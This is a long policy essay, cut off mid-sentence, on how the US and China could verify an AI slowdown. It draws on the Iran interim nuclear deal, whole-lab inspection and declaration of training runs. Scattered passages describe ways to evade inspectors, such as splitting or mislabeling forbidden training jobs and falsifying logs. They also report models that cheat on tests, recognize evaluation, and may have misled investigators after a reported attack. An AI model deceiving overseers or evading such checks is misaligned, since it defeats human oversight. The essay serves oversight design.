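In return Iran got sanctions relief that the White House valued at $6 billion to $7 billion. Most of it was $4.2 billion of Iran's own frozen money, which the other side would release in eight installments as long as the IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying. Two installments depended on progress in diluting the 20 percent uranium, and the last would come only on the final day. American officials said in a briefing, published by The Iran Primer as *Day 1 of Nuke Deal* (2014), that the remaining oil sanctions would cost Iran about $30 billion over the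 same six months. Iran therefore had reason to comply every month and to keep negotiating.

### From signature to start, and what came after

The freeze took effect on January 20, 2014, 57 days after the agreement. Negotiators spent most of that time turning a four-page text into detailed technical understandings, which they completed on January 12. The next day, they asked the IAEA to do the monitoring. The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) estimated the extra cost at about 6 million euros for six months, most of which had to come from voluntary contributions. The agency also planned to roughly double its inspection team. Its governing board did not meet to consider the work until January 24, four days after monitoring began.

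Six months was too short for the larger talks. The parties extended the deal to November 24, 2014, and then to June 30, 2015, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015). Both sides also took on further commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings* (2014) includes a July 2014 US government statement that both it and the IAEA judged that Iran had carried out its commitments. Negotiators finished the replacement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015, about 18 months after the freeze began. An interim deal on AI might also have to last three times as long as planned, which is a serious problem if breakout time is shrinking.

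The interim deal froze Iran's program during the negotiations, but it could not ensure that the final agreement would last. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began the strikes on Iran that *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

### What was already in place in Iran

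Before the Geneva deal, the IAEA already had inspectors, surveillance equipment and a legal basis for its work in Iran. It knew the declared plants and had records of what they held. Two weeks before the deal, the IAEA and Iran had also reached a separate agreement on practical steps to give inspectors more access and information within three months (IAEA and Iran, 2013). Much of the new work therefore consisted of doing existing work more often.

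AI has no such inspectorate, and neither the United States nor China has given the other a list of its data centers. The closest equivalents are domestic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China have introduced laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety and developers report what their systems can do. Those reports could help a government prepare its first declaration quickly, but the board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

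A US-China agreement would also involve a different bargain. Iran accepted inspections in exchange for money, and its negotiating partners did not open their own nuclear plants in return. The United States and China would each have to admit the other's inspectors or agree on a third party. Each would mainly gain information about the other's program, which matters little to a government that thinks it already knows enough.

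The freeze let centrifuges switch to permitted work, an approach that would carry over well to AI. An Iranian spokesman told reporters that none of the country's centrifuges would be idle. American officials replied that Iran could not feed uranium into additional machines, but confirmed that centrifuges that had been enriching uranium to 20 percent could switch to enriching it to 5 percent. An AI freeze could similarly let chips keep serving customers, so that companies kept most of their income.

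### The IAEA's tools and the record of other treaties

The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and what analysts find elsewhere. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools the agency uses and assessed how hard each would be to adapt to AI, who would have to cooperate, and how soon it could start. Krawec rates a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by AI companies is rated moderately feasible. Itemized lists of the hardware in each data center rank low, because no international body has the power to demand them.

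Hardware lists would be the most useful of the three for catching a secret training run, since they would help each side work out how many chips the other has and where they are. The low rating also assumes that a central authority would collect the lists, but two governments could exchange them directly, as Washington and Moscow did with data on their missiles.

A comparison of past treaties suggests that two states do not usually need a central authority to monitor compliance. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by whether the states themselves, an organization created by the treaty, or an existing organization such as the IAEA did the inspecting. In treaties between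 two states, the states inspected each other in 95 percent of mechanisms (58 of 61, according to the Centre's companion analysis, *Who Watches?*). In treaties among more than two states, institutions did the inspecting in 47.4 percent of mechanisms, compared with 4.9 percent in bilateral treaties.

Remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that report continuously, was also 8 to 9 times as common when institutions did the inspecting as when states inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with on-site inspections as a backstop. This design is reasonable, but the ratio is weak support for it. The percentages imply that only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms used institutional inspectors, so a few treaties could account for much of the difference. The three findings also cover only how treaties arranged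 their inspections, not whether the inspections caught cheating. For a quick deal, the ratio is mostly a warning that the United States and China would have few precedents to copy if they monitored each other's data centers remotely without an institution in between.

All 10 clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all 7 that forbid concealment, come from treaties between two states. A US–China agreement could easily include both kinds. Each side might promise, for example, not to hide a data center's cooling equipment from satellites.

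Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states tend not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful protector. States could be even more reluctant under an agreement between the United States and China, because the suspect would itself be a great power.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Staffing would be harder for AI inspections than for nuclear ones, because IAEA inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also go out of date faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A deal lasting a few months could avoid both problems by using borrowed engineers and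 expiring before its procedures go out of date.

Even if monitoring is set up within months, inspectors must still tell lawful uses of a chip from forbidden ones. Uranium also has lawful uses, but inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is. The 2013 deal allowed Iran to enrich up to 5 percent. There is no comparable measurement for chips, because the same hardware can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Even when inspectors know what is running, someone has to judge whether the result is dangerous.

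Software is also easy to copy. If Iran had moved enriched uranium to a secret plant, the declared plant would have held less than its records showed, and IAEA accounting relies on such gaps to detect diversion. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and doesn't change the number of chips. Better training methods are even harder to track, because researchers carry them in their heads.

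An AI freeze could not roll back progress as the 2013 agreement with Iran did. Iran diluted half of its uranium enriched to 20 percent and would have needed time to enrich it again. A company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, so the inspectors can at most make sure that declared chips are not running it.

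## A proposal for a three-month interim deal

Monitoring could start quickly in Kazakhstan and Iran because instruments or inspectors were already available. A September 2026 essay describes how the United States could reach an AI deal with China before either is available. The plan begins with two to four weeks of emergency decisions, which the author calls "the scramble". An interim deal then gives both governments about three months to build what they need for a durable deal that other countries would join. The last stage, safe superintelligence, comes only if people want it and know how to achieve it. Superintelligence here means AI far smarter than all of humanity combined.

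### Why the author expects a crisis

Treaties are slow because hundreds of experts have to settle definitions and numbers. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. The author doubts that a president who has just become alarmed about superintelligence would wait that long, and expects something closer to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy had 13 days and about 15 advisers. They were unsure what Moscow intended, and factions in both governments tried to sway the decision. In a similar AI crisis, a few people would make hard-to-reverse choices using whatever monitoring tools they already had.

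The deal that ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis relied on improvised checks. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for the Americans to photograph. This worked well for large objects that both sides could count. But the Americans did not know that the Soviets had also brought roughly 100 smaller nuclear warheads to Cuba, which stayed there until December.

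In the online note *mikko s shortform*, mikko argues that verifying a halt in AI development is much harder than removing missiles from Cuba. mikko imagines a Chinese lab reaching recursive self-improvement and gaining a possibly decisive lead within hours or days. A scramble of two to four weeks would be too slow in that case, so the plan works only if the alarm comes while the dangerous run is still months away.

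It also needs a president who is willing to act. The essay assumes a government that has definitely decided to take strong action. One reader replied that the main task before a scramble is to make sure someone in power starts it, and doubted that Trump could be persuaded. *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing on September 12, Trump called it a hoax.

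### The terms of the interim deal

Companies would keep developing AI until just before unconstrained recursive self-improvement. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes such self-improvement as the most plausible route to AI that people can no longer understand or control. It quotes an analogy by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, in which a pause means braking the car, while pacing means not bolting on a rocket engine unless the driver can turn it off.

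In the United States, the president would summon the leading AI companies to sign a charter listing what they promise not to do and how they would prove it to each other and to the government. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could offer rewards or apply pressure. Through the mutual checks, everyone could see which companies were keeping their word. A charter is also faster than legislation or regulation. A contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and companies could sue over an agency rule, which a single district judge could freeze.

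A charter has its own legal problem, because antitrust law punishes competitors for coordinating. Parekh notes that Amodei asked for a safe harbor, a legal protection for companies that choose to coordinate their pace. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access and the right to publish their findings. The charter's checks could take this form. By December he was asking for more than voluntary promises. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay on pacing lists five things AI legislation needs to include.

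The United States could begin alone because of its lead, but the author does not want it to go far without China or to give up too much of that lead. The two governments would most closely monitor the few data centers that could handle the largest training runs. They would use tools they already trust, such as intelligence services, satellites, inspectors and export data, and add newer devices only if security officials had already deployed and understood them. The author expects both countries to tolerate "scrappy, janky, and invasive" arrangements for a short time.

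The number of such data centers depends on how large a run has to be to be dangerous. Under the assumptions used earlier for the length of a run, completing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 32,000 chips. If the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's tally are all roughly as fast as an H100, they could fill about 600 clusters of that size. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 320,000 chips, and few sites could operate that many. Since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10²⁶ operations, a list of only the largest sites could leave out some that are capable of a dangerous run. It would also miss AI systems doing research at other sites.

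During the three months, the US government would run a crash program to develop better verification, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, which hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use in 2020. The federal government spent about $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief, and a tiny fraction of that would far exceed everything ever spent on AI verification.

### What leaders would ask

The essay lists more than two dozen questions that a president might ask in the emergency meeting. The table condenses them and identifies what monitoring would have to establish.

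| Subject | Questions for the president's advisers | What monitoring must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | How risky is it to continue without pacing, or without buying a few months? How much time is needed? How likely is loss of control? | Little directly |
| The lead over China | How big is it, and how much does China's progress depend on America's? What could slow China down? Could a Chinese breakthrough or stolen model weights erase the lead within a month? | Whether China is nearing a dangerous threshold, and whether it has large hidden data centers |
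| Use of the time | What should the durable deal look like? How much is more time worth for safety research, verification and preventing a concentration of power? How much of this work can trusted AI do? | Whether the new tools are good enough to move to the durable deal |
| The charter | What do companies promise, and who has to sign? Is stopping before recursive self-improvement the right rule? Should chip purchases and AI research slow too? How do companies protect their models from theft and control them? How does safety research continue without making AI more capable? | Whether companies keep their promises, when the stopping point arrives, how fast chips accumulate, and whether safety research is hiding something else |
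| The deal with China | What would each side do without a deal? What exactly would they agree to, and what would make China trust it? What rewards and threats should Washington use? How does the deal end, and who approves resuming? | What each side can show the other, and whether the conditions for ending the deal have been met |

The second row is the most urgent for Washington. Existing intelligence can find large hidden data centers but is much less able to show whether China is approaching a threshold, so a president would probably know fairly well where China's data centers are but know little about the work done in them.

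### How long China would take to catch up

The author guesses that China would need roughly 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped. The author starts from a six-month gap between current Chinese models and the American frontier, then puts China 8 to 10 months behind "Mythos-class" capability because its supply of computing power is growing later than America's. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that Anthropic had discovered by March 2026 that its Mythos model had hacking abilities comparable to a nation-state's. The author adds the remaining months because China could no longer observe new American advances or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

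The starting gap is uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. A developer has an interest in making its own gap look small. But if the gap is three months and the author's other allowances are correct, the range falls to 7 to 11 months.

Chinese companies also might not lose distillation. If American companies kept selling access to their last and best models, Chinese companies could still learn from the outputs. Keeping those models unreleased would make the lead last longer, but the American companies would lose income. Theft could end the lead much sooner, so one question in the essay is whether the charter should require security strong enough to keep out a foreign government.

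If the estimate is roughly right, Washington can tolerate imperfect monitoring of China for three months. Even if China ignored the interim deal completely, it would still be 7 to 11 months short of the American stopping point when the deal ended.

American companies would be closest to recursive self-improvement, so a breakout in those three months would most likely be American. China would therefore need good access to American data centers from the first week, and it might not be satisfied with a promise backed by a voluntary charter among American companies. The essay includes the question of what would make China trust a deal, but the monitoring problems it discusses mostly concern what China might hide.

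China also has to want the deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept limits on the pace of AI development that leave it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade. A three-month freeze is easier to accept because it is temporary. But a lasting deal would have to settle whether China may catch up, and Beijing would want to know the answer before the freeze began.

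An extension would use up much of the margin. If the deal overran by the same proportion as Iran's did, it would last nine months. By the essay's figures, if China had cheated throughout, it could then be one month from the American stopping point. Monitoring that was good enough in the first month would therefore no longer be adequate.

### Stopping later or stopping now

One reader of the essay replied that pausing now is simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later and then doing it at the right moment, and that a pause becomes more fragile as dangerous capabilities get closer. If AI development stops a year's work short of the danger, a cheater has to work in secret for a year, which gives the other side many chances to notice. If it stops only a month short, the cheater could get there because of one missed inspection.

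The right moment is also hard to recognize. The author lists "How would we know when the condition has started to bind?" as an open question. AI companies already use models in their research, and the companies closest to the limit would gain the most from saying they had not reached it. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on which signs to look for. Wagman wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A sign might be the first run above an agreed size, or AI systems completing an agreed set of research tasks without help.

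The author rejects an immediate pause mainly because there is no political will for it, but also because experience with frontier models has been useful and may help researchers align later ones. Readers disputed both points. One was unsure whether a plain pause would attract less support than verified pacing, and thought that most of the past year's best safety papers had used smaller models. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans considered AI development too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. But the question was about speed, and people who worry about jobs or electricity might not support a halt.

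*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the July staff statement for not asking for an immediate slowdown. The interim deal also postpones the stop, but this leaves the hardest decision until there is the least time to make it.

### Is a rough deal better than waiting?

The best argument for a rough deal is that AI development continues while governments wait for a strong one. If strong verification takes the five years that Harack and colleagues expect, and companies automate AI research by 2028, a government that insists on strong verification first will have no deal when it needs one.

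But inspections can expose secrets. If an inspection led to the theft of model weights, it would destroy the lead that makes rough monitoring tolerable. Much of the elaborate technology that the author wants to postpone is meant to prevent such leaks.

One reader who supports rough deals suggested avoiding this problem by choosing limits that inspectors can check without learning much. Large-scale pretraining usually needs very fast links between racks of chips, often InfiniBand. An inspector could walk through a training site and confirm by eye that the racks lack these links. The presence or absence of cables reveals nothing that would help anyone steal a model. Governments could then move to more intrusive tiers of access as the tools and political support improved.

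According to the reader, this check does not limit algorithmic research. It would also do little against reinforcement learning, which depends less on fast links. Some large clusters use high-speed Ethernet, so inspectors would have to look for more than one kind of equipment. Companies would resist, because serving the largest models can also require fast links. Still, inspectors could begin within days, and reconnecting a large site would take time and might be visible.

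Whether rough monitoring is enough also depends on what the crisis has led each leader to believe. Leaders who think the winner will take everything are tempted to cheat unless timely detection is nearly certain, and spies, satellites and a few inspectors are unlikely to provide that certainty. They have no such temptation if they expect to lose control of the AI. A frightening incident could push them toward either belief. These beliefs may matter more to a rough deal than any sensor, and the author lists "genuine beliefs about loss of control" among the neglected subjects.

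### What has to exist before the crisis

The author would postpone elaborate technology mostly because more resources would be available later. Fewer than 100 people now work full time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and the author would not be surprised if that number grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 after a scramble. That could mean as many as 10,000 to 100,000 people, compared with about 2,500 at the IAEA. They would include experts in arms control and in defending against foreign governments, and capable AI systems might do some of the work. Cryptographic proofs of training and hardware that enforces rules inside chips could therefore wait, especially since a government in crisis would not trust them on the first day.

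The small group working now should concentrate on what a president could use immediately. The essay's examples are inspection procedures, satellite and heat monitoring, records of chip supply, and software that can attest to what a computer is running. It also recommends prizes to attract people from other fields, a survey of how existing intelligence tools could help, and a memo for the emergency meeting. One sympathetic reader could think of at most a couple of weeks of work that needed doing in advance, which suggests the list needs more detail.

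Others replied that some technical research has to start early even if nobody can use it on the first day. A well-funded program can hire engineers quickly, but they still have to build a prototype, let hostile experts attack it, fix the flaws those experts find and persuade two suspicious governments to install it. Operation Warp Speed supports this objection. When it began in May 2020, a leading vaccine was already in human trials, after years of research on related viruses. The first authorization still took about seven months, more than twice as long as the interim deal would last. Without existing prototypes, an equally urgent program for AI monitoring could easily reach the end of its three months with nothing to install.

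Early work also addresses the author's point about trust. Under the essay's proposal, governments could use new tools that security officials already know, but officials can't get to know a tool until someone has built it. Panda also favors an early start and proposes an exchange of verification experts. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy paper recommends keeping American options open by spending now on measures such as technology to verify possible agreements and "break-glass" plans for crises.

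The two camps disagree less than their argument suggests. One reader who defends early research still considers a prototype that checks inference much more valuable than a cryptographic proof of training, because governments could deploy the prototype soon after a scramble. Monitors that attach to existing data centers may not be ready for the first week, but governments could also install them within the three months if engineers test them beforehand.

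## Inspectors inside the AI companies

Governments could also send inspectors before any new devices are ready. In August 2026, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed in AI Frontiers that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, which they call whole-lab inspection. They think it could verify even detailed limits on AI development, and that only the political will is missing.

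### What the inspectors would get

Inspectors could enter offices and data centers, examine equipment and question employees. They could also read, but not change, staff communications, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to that of a company's chief information security officer, but without the power to run anything.

They argue that inspections need no new technology because AI companies already monitor their own work closely. Most record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. They also log the experiments and computing jobs that staff submit. A company would mainly have to give inspectors accounts on its existing systems. Inspectors could then direct AI agents, either the company's own or ones they trusted more, to search the files for possible violations.

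Outsiders get much less access today. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that testers of new models often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they cannot finish thorough tests before a release. But companies have occasionally given outsiders more access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a researcher to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The researcher had access to internal systems, could question staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that a company can let an outsider probe its systems without stopping work, though Anthropic chose to cooperate and METR does not work for a rival government.

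American rules may also obstruct inspections. Lawfare criticized a 2026 US ban on foreign nationals' access to flagship models, noting that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. Chinese inspectors would need an exemption from any such rule.

### One day of inspection

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. An inspector starts by reviewing the previous day's jobs, ranked by chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

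| Job | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Approved safety training | 15,000 | 360,000 |
| "Code-repair evaluation" | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| About 4,000 small jobs | 12,000 | 288,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 3,000 | 72,000 |

The third job looks odd because an evaluation only tests a model and would rarely need 10,000 chips all day. The inspector opens the job's record and finds that an AI agent started it at two in the morning. The job's code saves a new version of the model's weights every 20 minutes. Testing leaves the weights unchanged, so this job is training the model. The inspector searches the company's messages for the job's name, finds an engineer who discussed it, and goes to ask the engineer why an evaluation is changing the model.

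The engineer may have a good explanation, such as that the job is part of the approved safety training and someone copied an old label. The inspector can check this by reading the training data. If the data consists of tasks in designing better AI models, and nobody can say who approved the job, the inspector reports a possible violation that evening. Under the earlier assumptions about the length of a run, 10,000 chips would complete about a third of one percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations in a day, so the report would come very early in the run.

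A careful cheater would stay off the top of the list by splitting the work into small jobs. Harack and colleagues think that checking a random sample of these would be enough to catch a major attempt. If 400 of the 4,000 small jobs were part of a forbidden project, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. The inspector would still have to recognize that job as part of the project, which is harder because a single piece looks more innocent than the whole.

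Those 400 jobs would occupy only about 1,200 chips, which would need more than six years to complete 10²⁶ operations. It would therefore be hard to hide a large training run in small jobs, but easier to hide the experiments that lead up to one. Under recursive self-improvement, AI agents would be running many such experiments.

### Which rules inspectors could check

Choussat and Khoja's first concern is automated AI research. Besides auditing the largest jobs, inspectors could enforce limits on how long AI agents work without a person and on how many chips the company uses to run models for its own use. They could also enforce a ban on agents starting training runs or approving releases. Some of these rules would be easy to check, since inspectors should be able to see from the logs who or what started each job. They would find it harder to decide whether a permitted AI safety experiment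 also makes models more capable.

The second set of rules would limit post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining and is now largely reinforcement learning. Inspectors would measure how much more capable and efficient a model had become, and could forbid its release or the kind of training that produced it. They could also see which skills the training data was meant to improve. The rules would still allow training that makes models safer, as well as narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine and formally verified code (software mathematically proven to work as specified). But a model that gets better at writing verified code will probably also get better at writing code for AI research.

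Tests of a model's capabilities are also becoming less reliable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognize when someone is testing them. Inspectors with access to the training data would at least not have to rely on test scores alone.

The third rule would restrict some data centers to inference. Inspectors could confirm that a company had refitted a site so that pretraining was impossible there, and that the switches for shutting down the site's AI systems worked.

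### Tiers of access

Choussat, the reader who also suggested checking by eye that racks of chips lack high-speed cables (see the previous section), thinks of verification as a series of tiers. Each further tier lets inspectors check more kinds of rules but requires the inspected side to reveal more. The table's first row is Choussat's cable check, the last is whole-lab inspection, and the rows between them are illustrative.

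| What inspectors see | What they can verify | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Racks and cables | The site lacks the fast links that large-scale pretraining usually needs | Layout and number of chips |
| A list of jobs with chip-hours | No declared job is larger than agreed | How the company divides its chips between research and customers |
| Code and data for selected jobs | Those jobs are what the company says they are | Some training methods |
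| All logs, code and communications | What staff and AI agents are working on, and who approved it | Most of the company's methods and plans |

Choussat would start with the least intrusive tiers. This makes sense if the aim is to slow pretraining, but the cable check does not restrict algorithmic research and, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns, may barely slow reinforcement learning. An agreement to prevent recursive self-improvement would therefore need to give inspectors at least the job list and some of the code from the start. The closer the danger, the less time there would be to phase in this access.

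The two governments could also make the tier of access depend on how suspicious the inspectors are. In the invented example, the inspector looked at the list of every job but read the code of only one. If inspectors had to give a reason before opening code or messages, the company would keep most of its methods private on an ordinary day. But if a forbidden job had a convincing false label, inspectors might never find a reason to open its code.

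### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Whole-lab inspection would show a company's methods to officials of a rival state. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would change little, because AI companies already leak. Researchers change employers, publish papers and post breakthroughs on internal chat. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce employees, break into networks, and hide spyware in equipment before it reaches the data center. Choussat and Khoja expect that any country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival, which would catch up in algorithms even without inspections.

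Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection gives away no extra secrets if the inspecting state's spies would already have learned everything an inspector might see by accident. But they do not expect spying to be that reliable, because security practices change, and they doubt it would work equally well for both sides. The side with the better spies would give up an advantage by agreeing to mutual inspection.

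Inspectors would also learn more than spies, and sooner. A spy might steal a description of one successful method, but an inspector who can search all the logs could follow the research as it happens. The logs would also include failed experiments, which a rival could then avoid repeating. If a method would otherwise have leaked after six months, inspection could eliminate that lead.

The argument about leaks also raises the question of why inspectors are necessary. If spies could reliably find out what a rival's companies were doing, the two governments could rely on them to catch cheating. Choussat and Khoja could answer that a spy may need only a single file to steal a method, whereas an inspector has to see nearly everything to be confident that nobody is doing forbidden work. This is a good answer, but it means that inspectors would see far more than spies do now.

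Inspections would mostly hurt the United States, because its companies are ahead and Chinese inspectors would have more to learn. The harm would be smaller while the deal lasted, since neither side could apply what it learned to a forbidden training run. But if the deal collapsed, inspectors would still remember what they had read.

Model weights are easier to protect than ideas, because inspectors could test a model on the company's own machines without taking a copy. But the company's files would also describe how it guards the weights, which would help a thief. Under the interim deal in the previous section, rough monitoring of China is acceptable because the United States is ahead. The United States would therefore have good reason to withhold security files from inspectors, even if that also hid a few things they should see.

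Inspectors could avoid some of the remaining drawbacks by reading files only on the company's premises, using machines that cannot copy them. Nuclear inspectors have accepted comparable restrictions. Harack and colleagues mention protocols under which inspectors weighed an object or measured its exterior without looking at it directly, or the hosts covered sensitive parts. But such rules take time to negotiate. The verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty was 500 pages long, and an interim deal would have to be only a few pages long.

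### What inspectors could miss

Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads by hand. If that was possible, they write, inspectors can certainly check work logs. Unlike a warhead, though, a work log is a record made by the side being inspected.

Inspectors who walk around a data center without special tools learn almost nothing about its computations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an inspector using only human senses is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector can see the building, the equipment and the connections between machines, which is enough to check an inventory or confirm that a cable is missing. To find out what the chips are computing, the inspector has to consult the company's records.

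Inspectors can also overlook equipment. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI), plans for a state that hides hardware inside servers so well that a trained inspector would not find it. And there are too many chips to examine them all often. Harack and colleagues consider it feasible to check all the hardware in a data center once, then recheck small portions at random or after repairs, but not to keep inspecting everything.

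Even an honest company's records may be incomplete. METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and inspectors who relied on a company's monitoring would be exposed to the same kind of vulnerabilities. A dishonest company, or one acting on its government's orders, could mislabel jobs, discuss forbidden work on private phones or keep some machines out of its logs. Inspectors would have to compare the logs with evidence that is harder to fake, such as the number of chips in the building and the electricity they use.

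The investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how difficult it is to read such records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free credits.

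The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them, because the agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied broader data when the investigators asked, but that data still left out a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published report, though the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted otherwise.

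Inspectors under an agreement would have a right to the files and would not have to worry about being invited back. But their hosts might be hiding something, and many of the files might be in a foreign language. The inspectors would also have little time. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of a single incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. By then, a large run could be over. Inspectors with read-only access could not stop a suspicious job, so an agreement would need to specify who can pause one during an investigation, and for how long.

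Interviews would be less useful than they might seem. Harack and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, a state can keep anyone who has seen a violation away from inspectors, or give the forbidden work only to people it trusts. Even a convincing account of what one team at a company does would not prove that no other team exists.

A large forbidden training run inside an inspected company would be hard to hide. For several weeks, the company would have to invent a false account of what tens of thousands of chips were doing, falsify logs that match the code and employees' messages, and have hundreds of employees give inspectors consistent answers. A state planning to cheat would probably find it easier to use a site that inspectors never enter.

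### Military and intelligence projects

Choussat and Khoja propose inspecting frontier AI companies and looking for undeclared projects elsewhere through chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. But both governments would very likely refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a military data center, even if its existence were known. A reader of the article raised this objection and added that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology.

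One answer is that refusing inspection would justify pressure, including sabotage. States have treated nuclear sites closed to inspectors in much the same way. But states also refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. If the United States and China both closed their military sites to inspectors, neither could learn much from the other's refusal.

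An ordinary company that does classified work for the military could declare part of a data center off limits, and inspectors could not tell whether a forbidden run was taking place there. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive military assets where possible. For an interim deal, companies might have to move classified work to separate buildings before inspections began, and the move could take longer than negotiating the deal.

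The two governments could instead limit the number of chips at exempt sites without asking what the chips are used for. A limit of 10,000 chips, for example, would allow no more computation than the small hidden site that they could tolerate under a short deal. Each government would have to disclose roughly how much computing power its military has, and would need some way to confirm the other's figure.

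Inspectors at the companies could also provide indirect evidence about military projects. A state that wanted to move a frontier training program to a closed site would need the company's code and weights, and probably many of its best researchers. Inspectors who read the logs every day might notice a large file transfer, or see that 50 senior engineers had stopped submitting jobs in the same week.

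## A duty to declare large training runs

A duty to declare large training runs would reveal much less to a rival than placing inspectors inside an AI company, where they could read almost everything its staff write. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must each announce in advance any run above a set number of operations and let the other side monitor it. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, chose a demanding case to study the problems of verification and does not offer it as a finished design.

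Each country's laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site. Other countries would have to cooperate, since companies from either side could rent chips abroad.

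### Warning without restraint

Each state could carry out training runs of any size, even ten times as large as any before, as long as it declared them. The declaration would give its rival time to respond. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes about 29 days, so if the state had to declare it two weeks before the start, the rival would have about six weeks before the run ended to strengthen its cyber defenses, speed up its own work or ask for talks.

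Daley thinks both sides could want a duty to declare large training runs if they expect development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and if they would lose more by scrambling to respond to a surprise than they would gain from secrecy. If a lead could become permanent, advance warning would help only the side that is behind. The United States is currently ahead, so a president who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything would have little reason to give China six weeks' notice.

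Declaring runs could also speed up the race. If China declared a run three times as large as Washington expected, American companies would have a strong argument for starting a larger one. Daley accepts that disclosure may be reassuring or destabilizing, depending on how decisive each side thinks the race is. The arrangement would be more useful if the two governments later agreed on a limit, because they would already have records of each run's size.

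### Why proof of compliance exposes weakness

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspections to confirm compliance would also show the other side more than whether a state is complying. They consider the obvious explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its good faith by allowing inspections.

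In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. If both value the near future about as much as the present, the inspected side keeps the deal when

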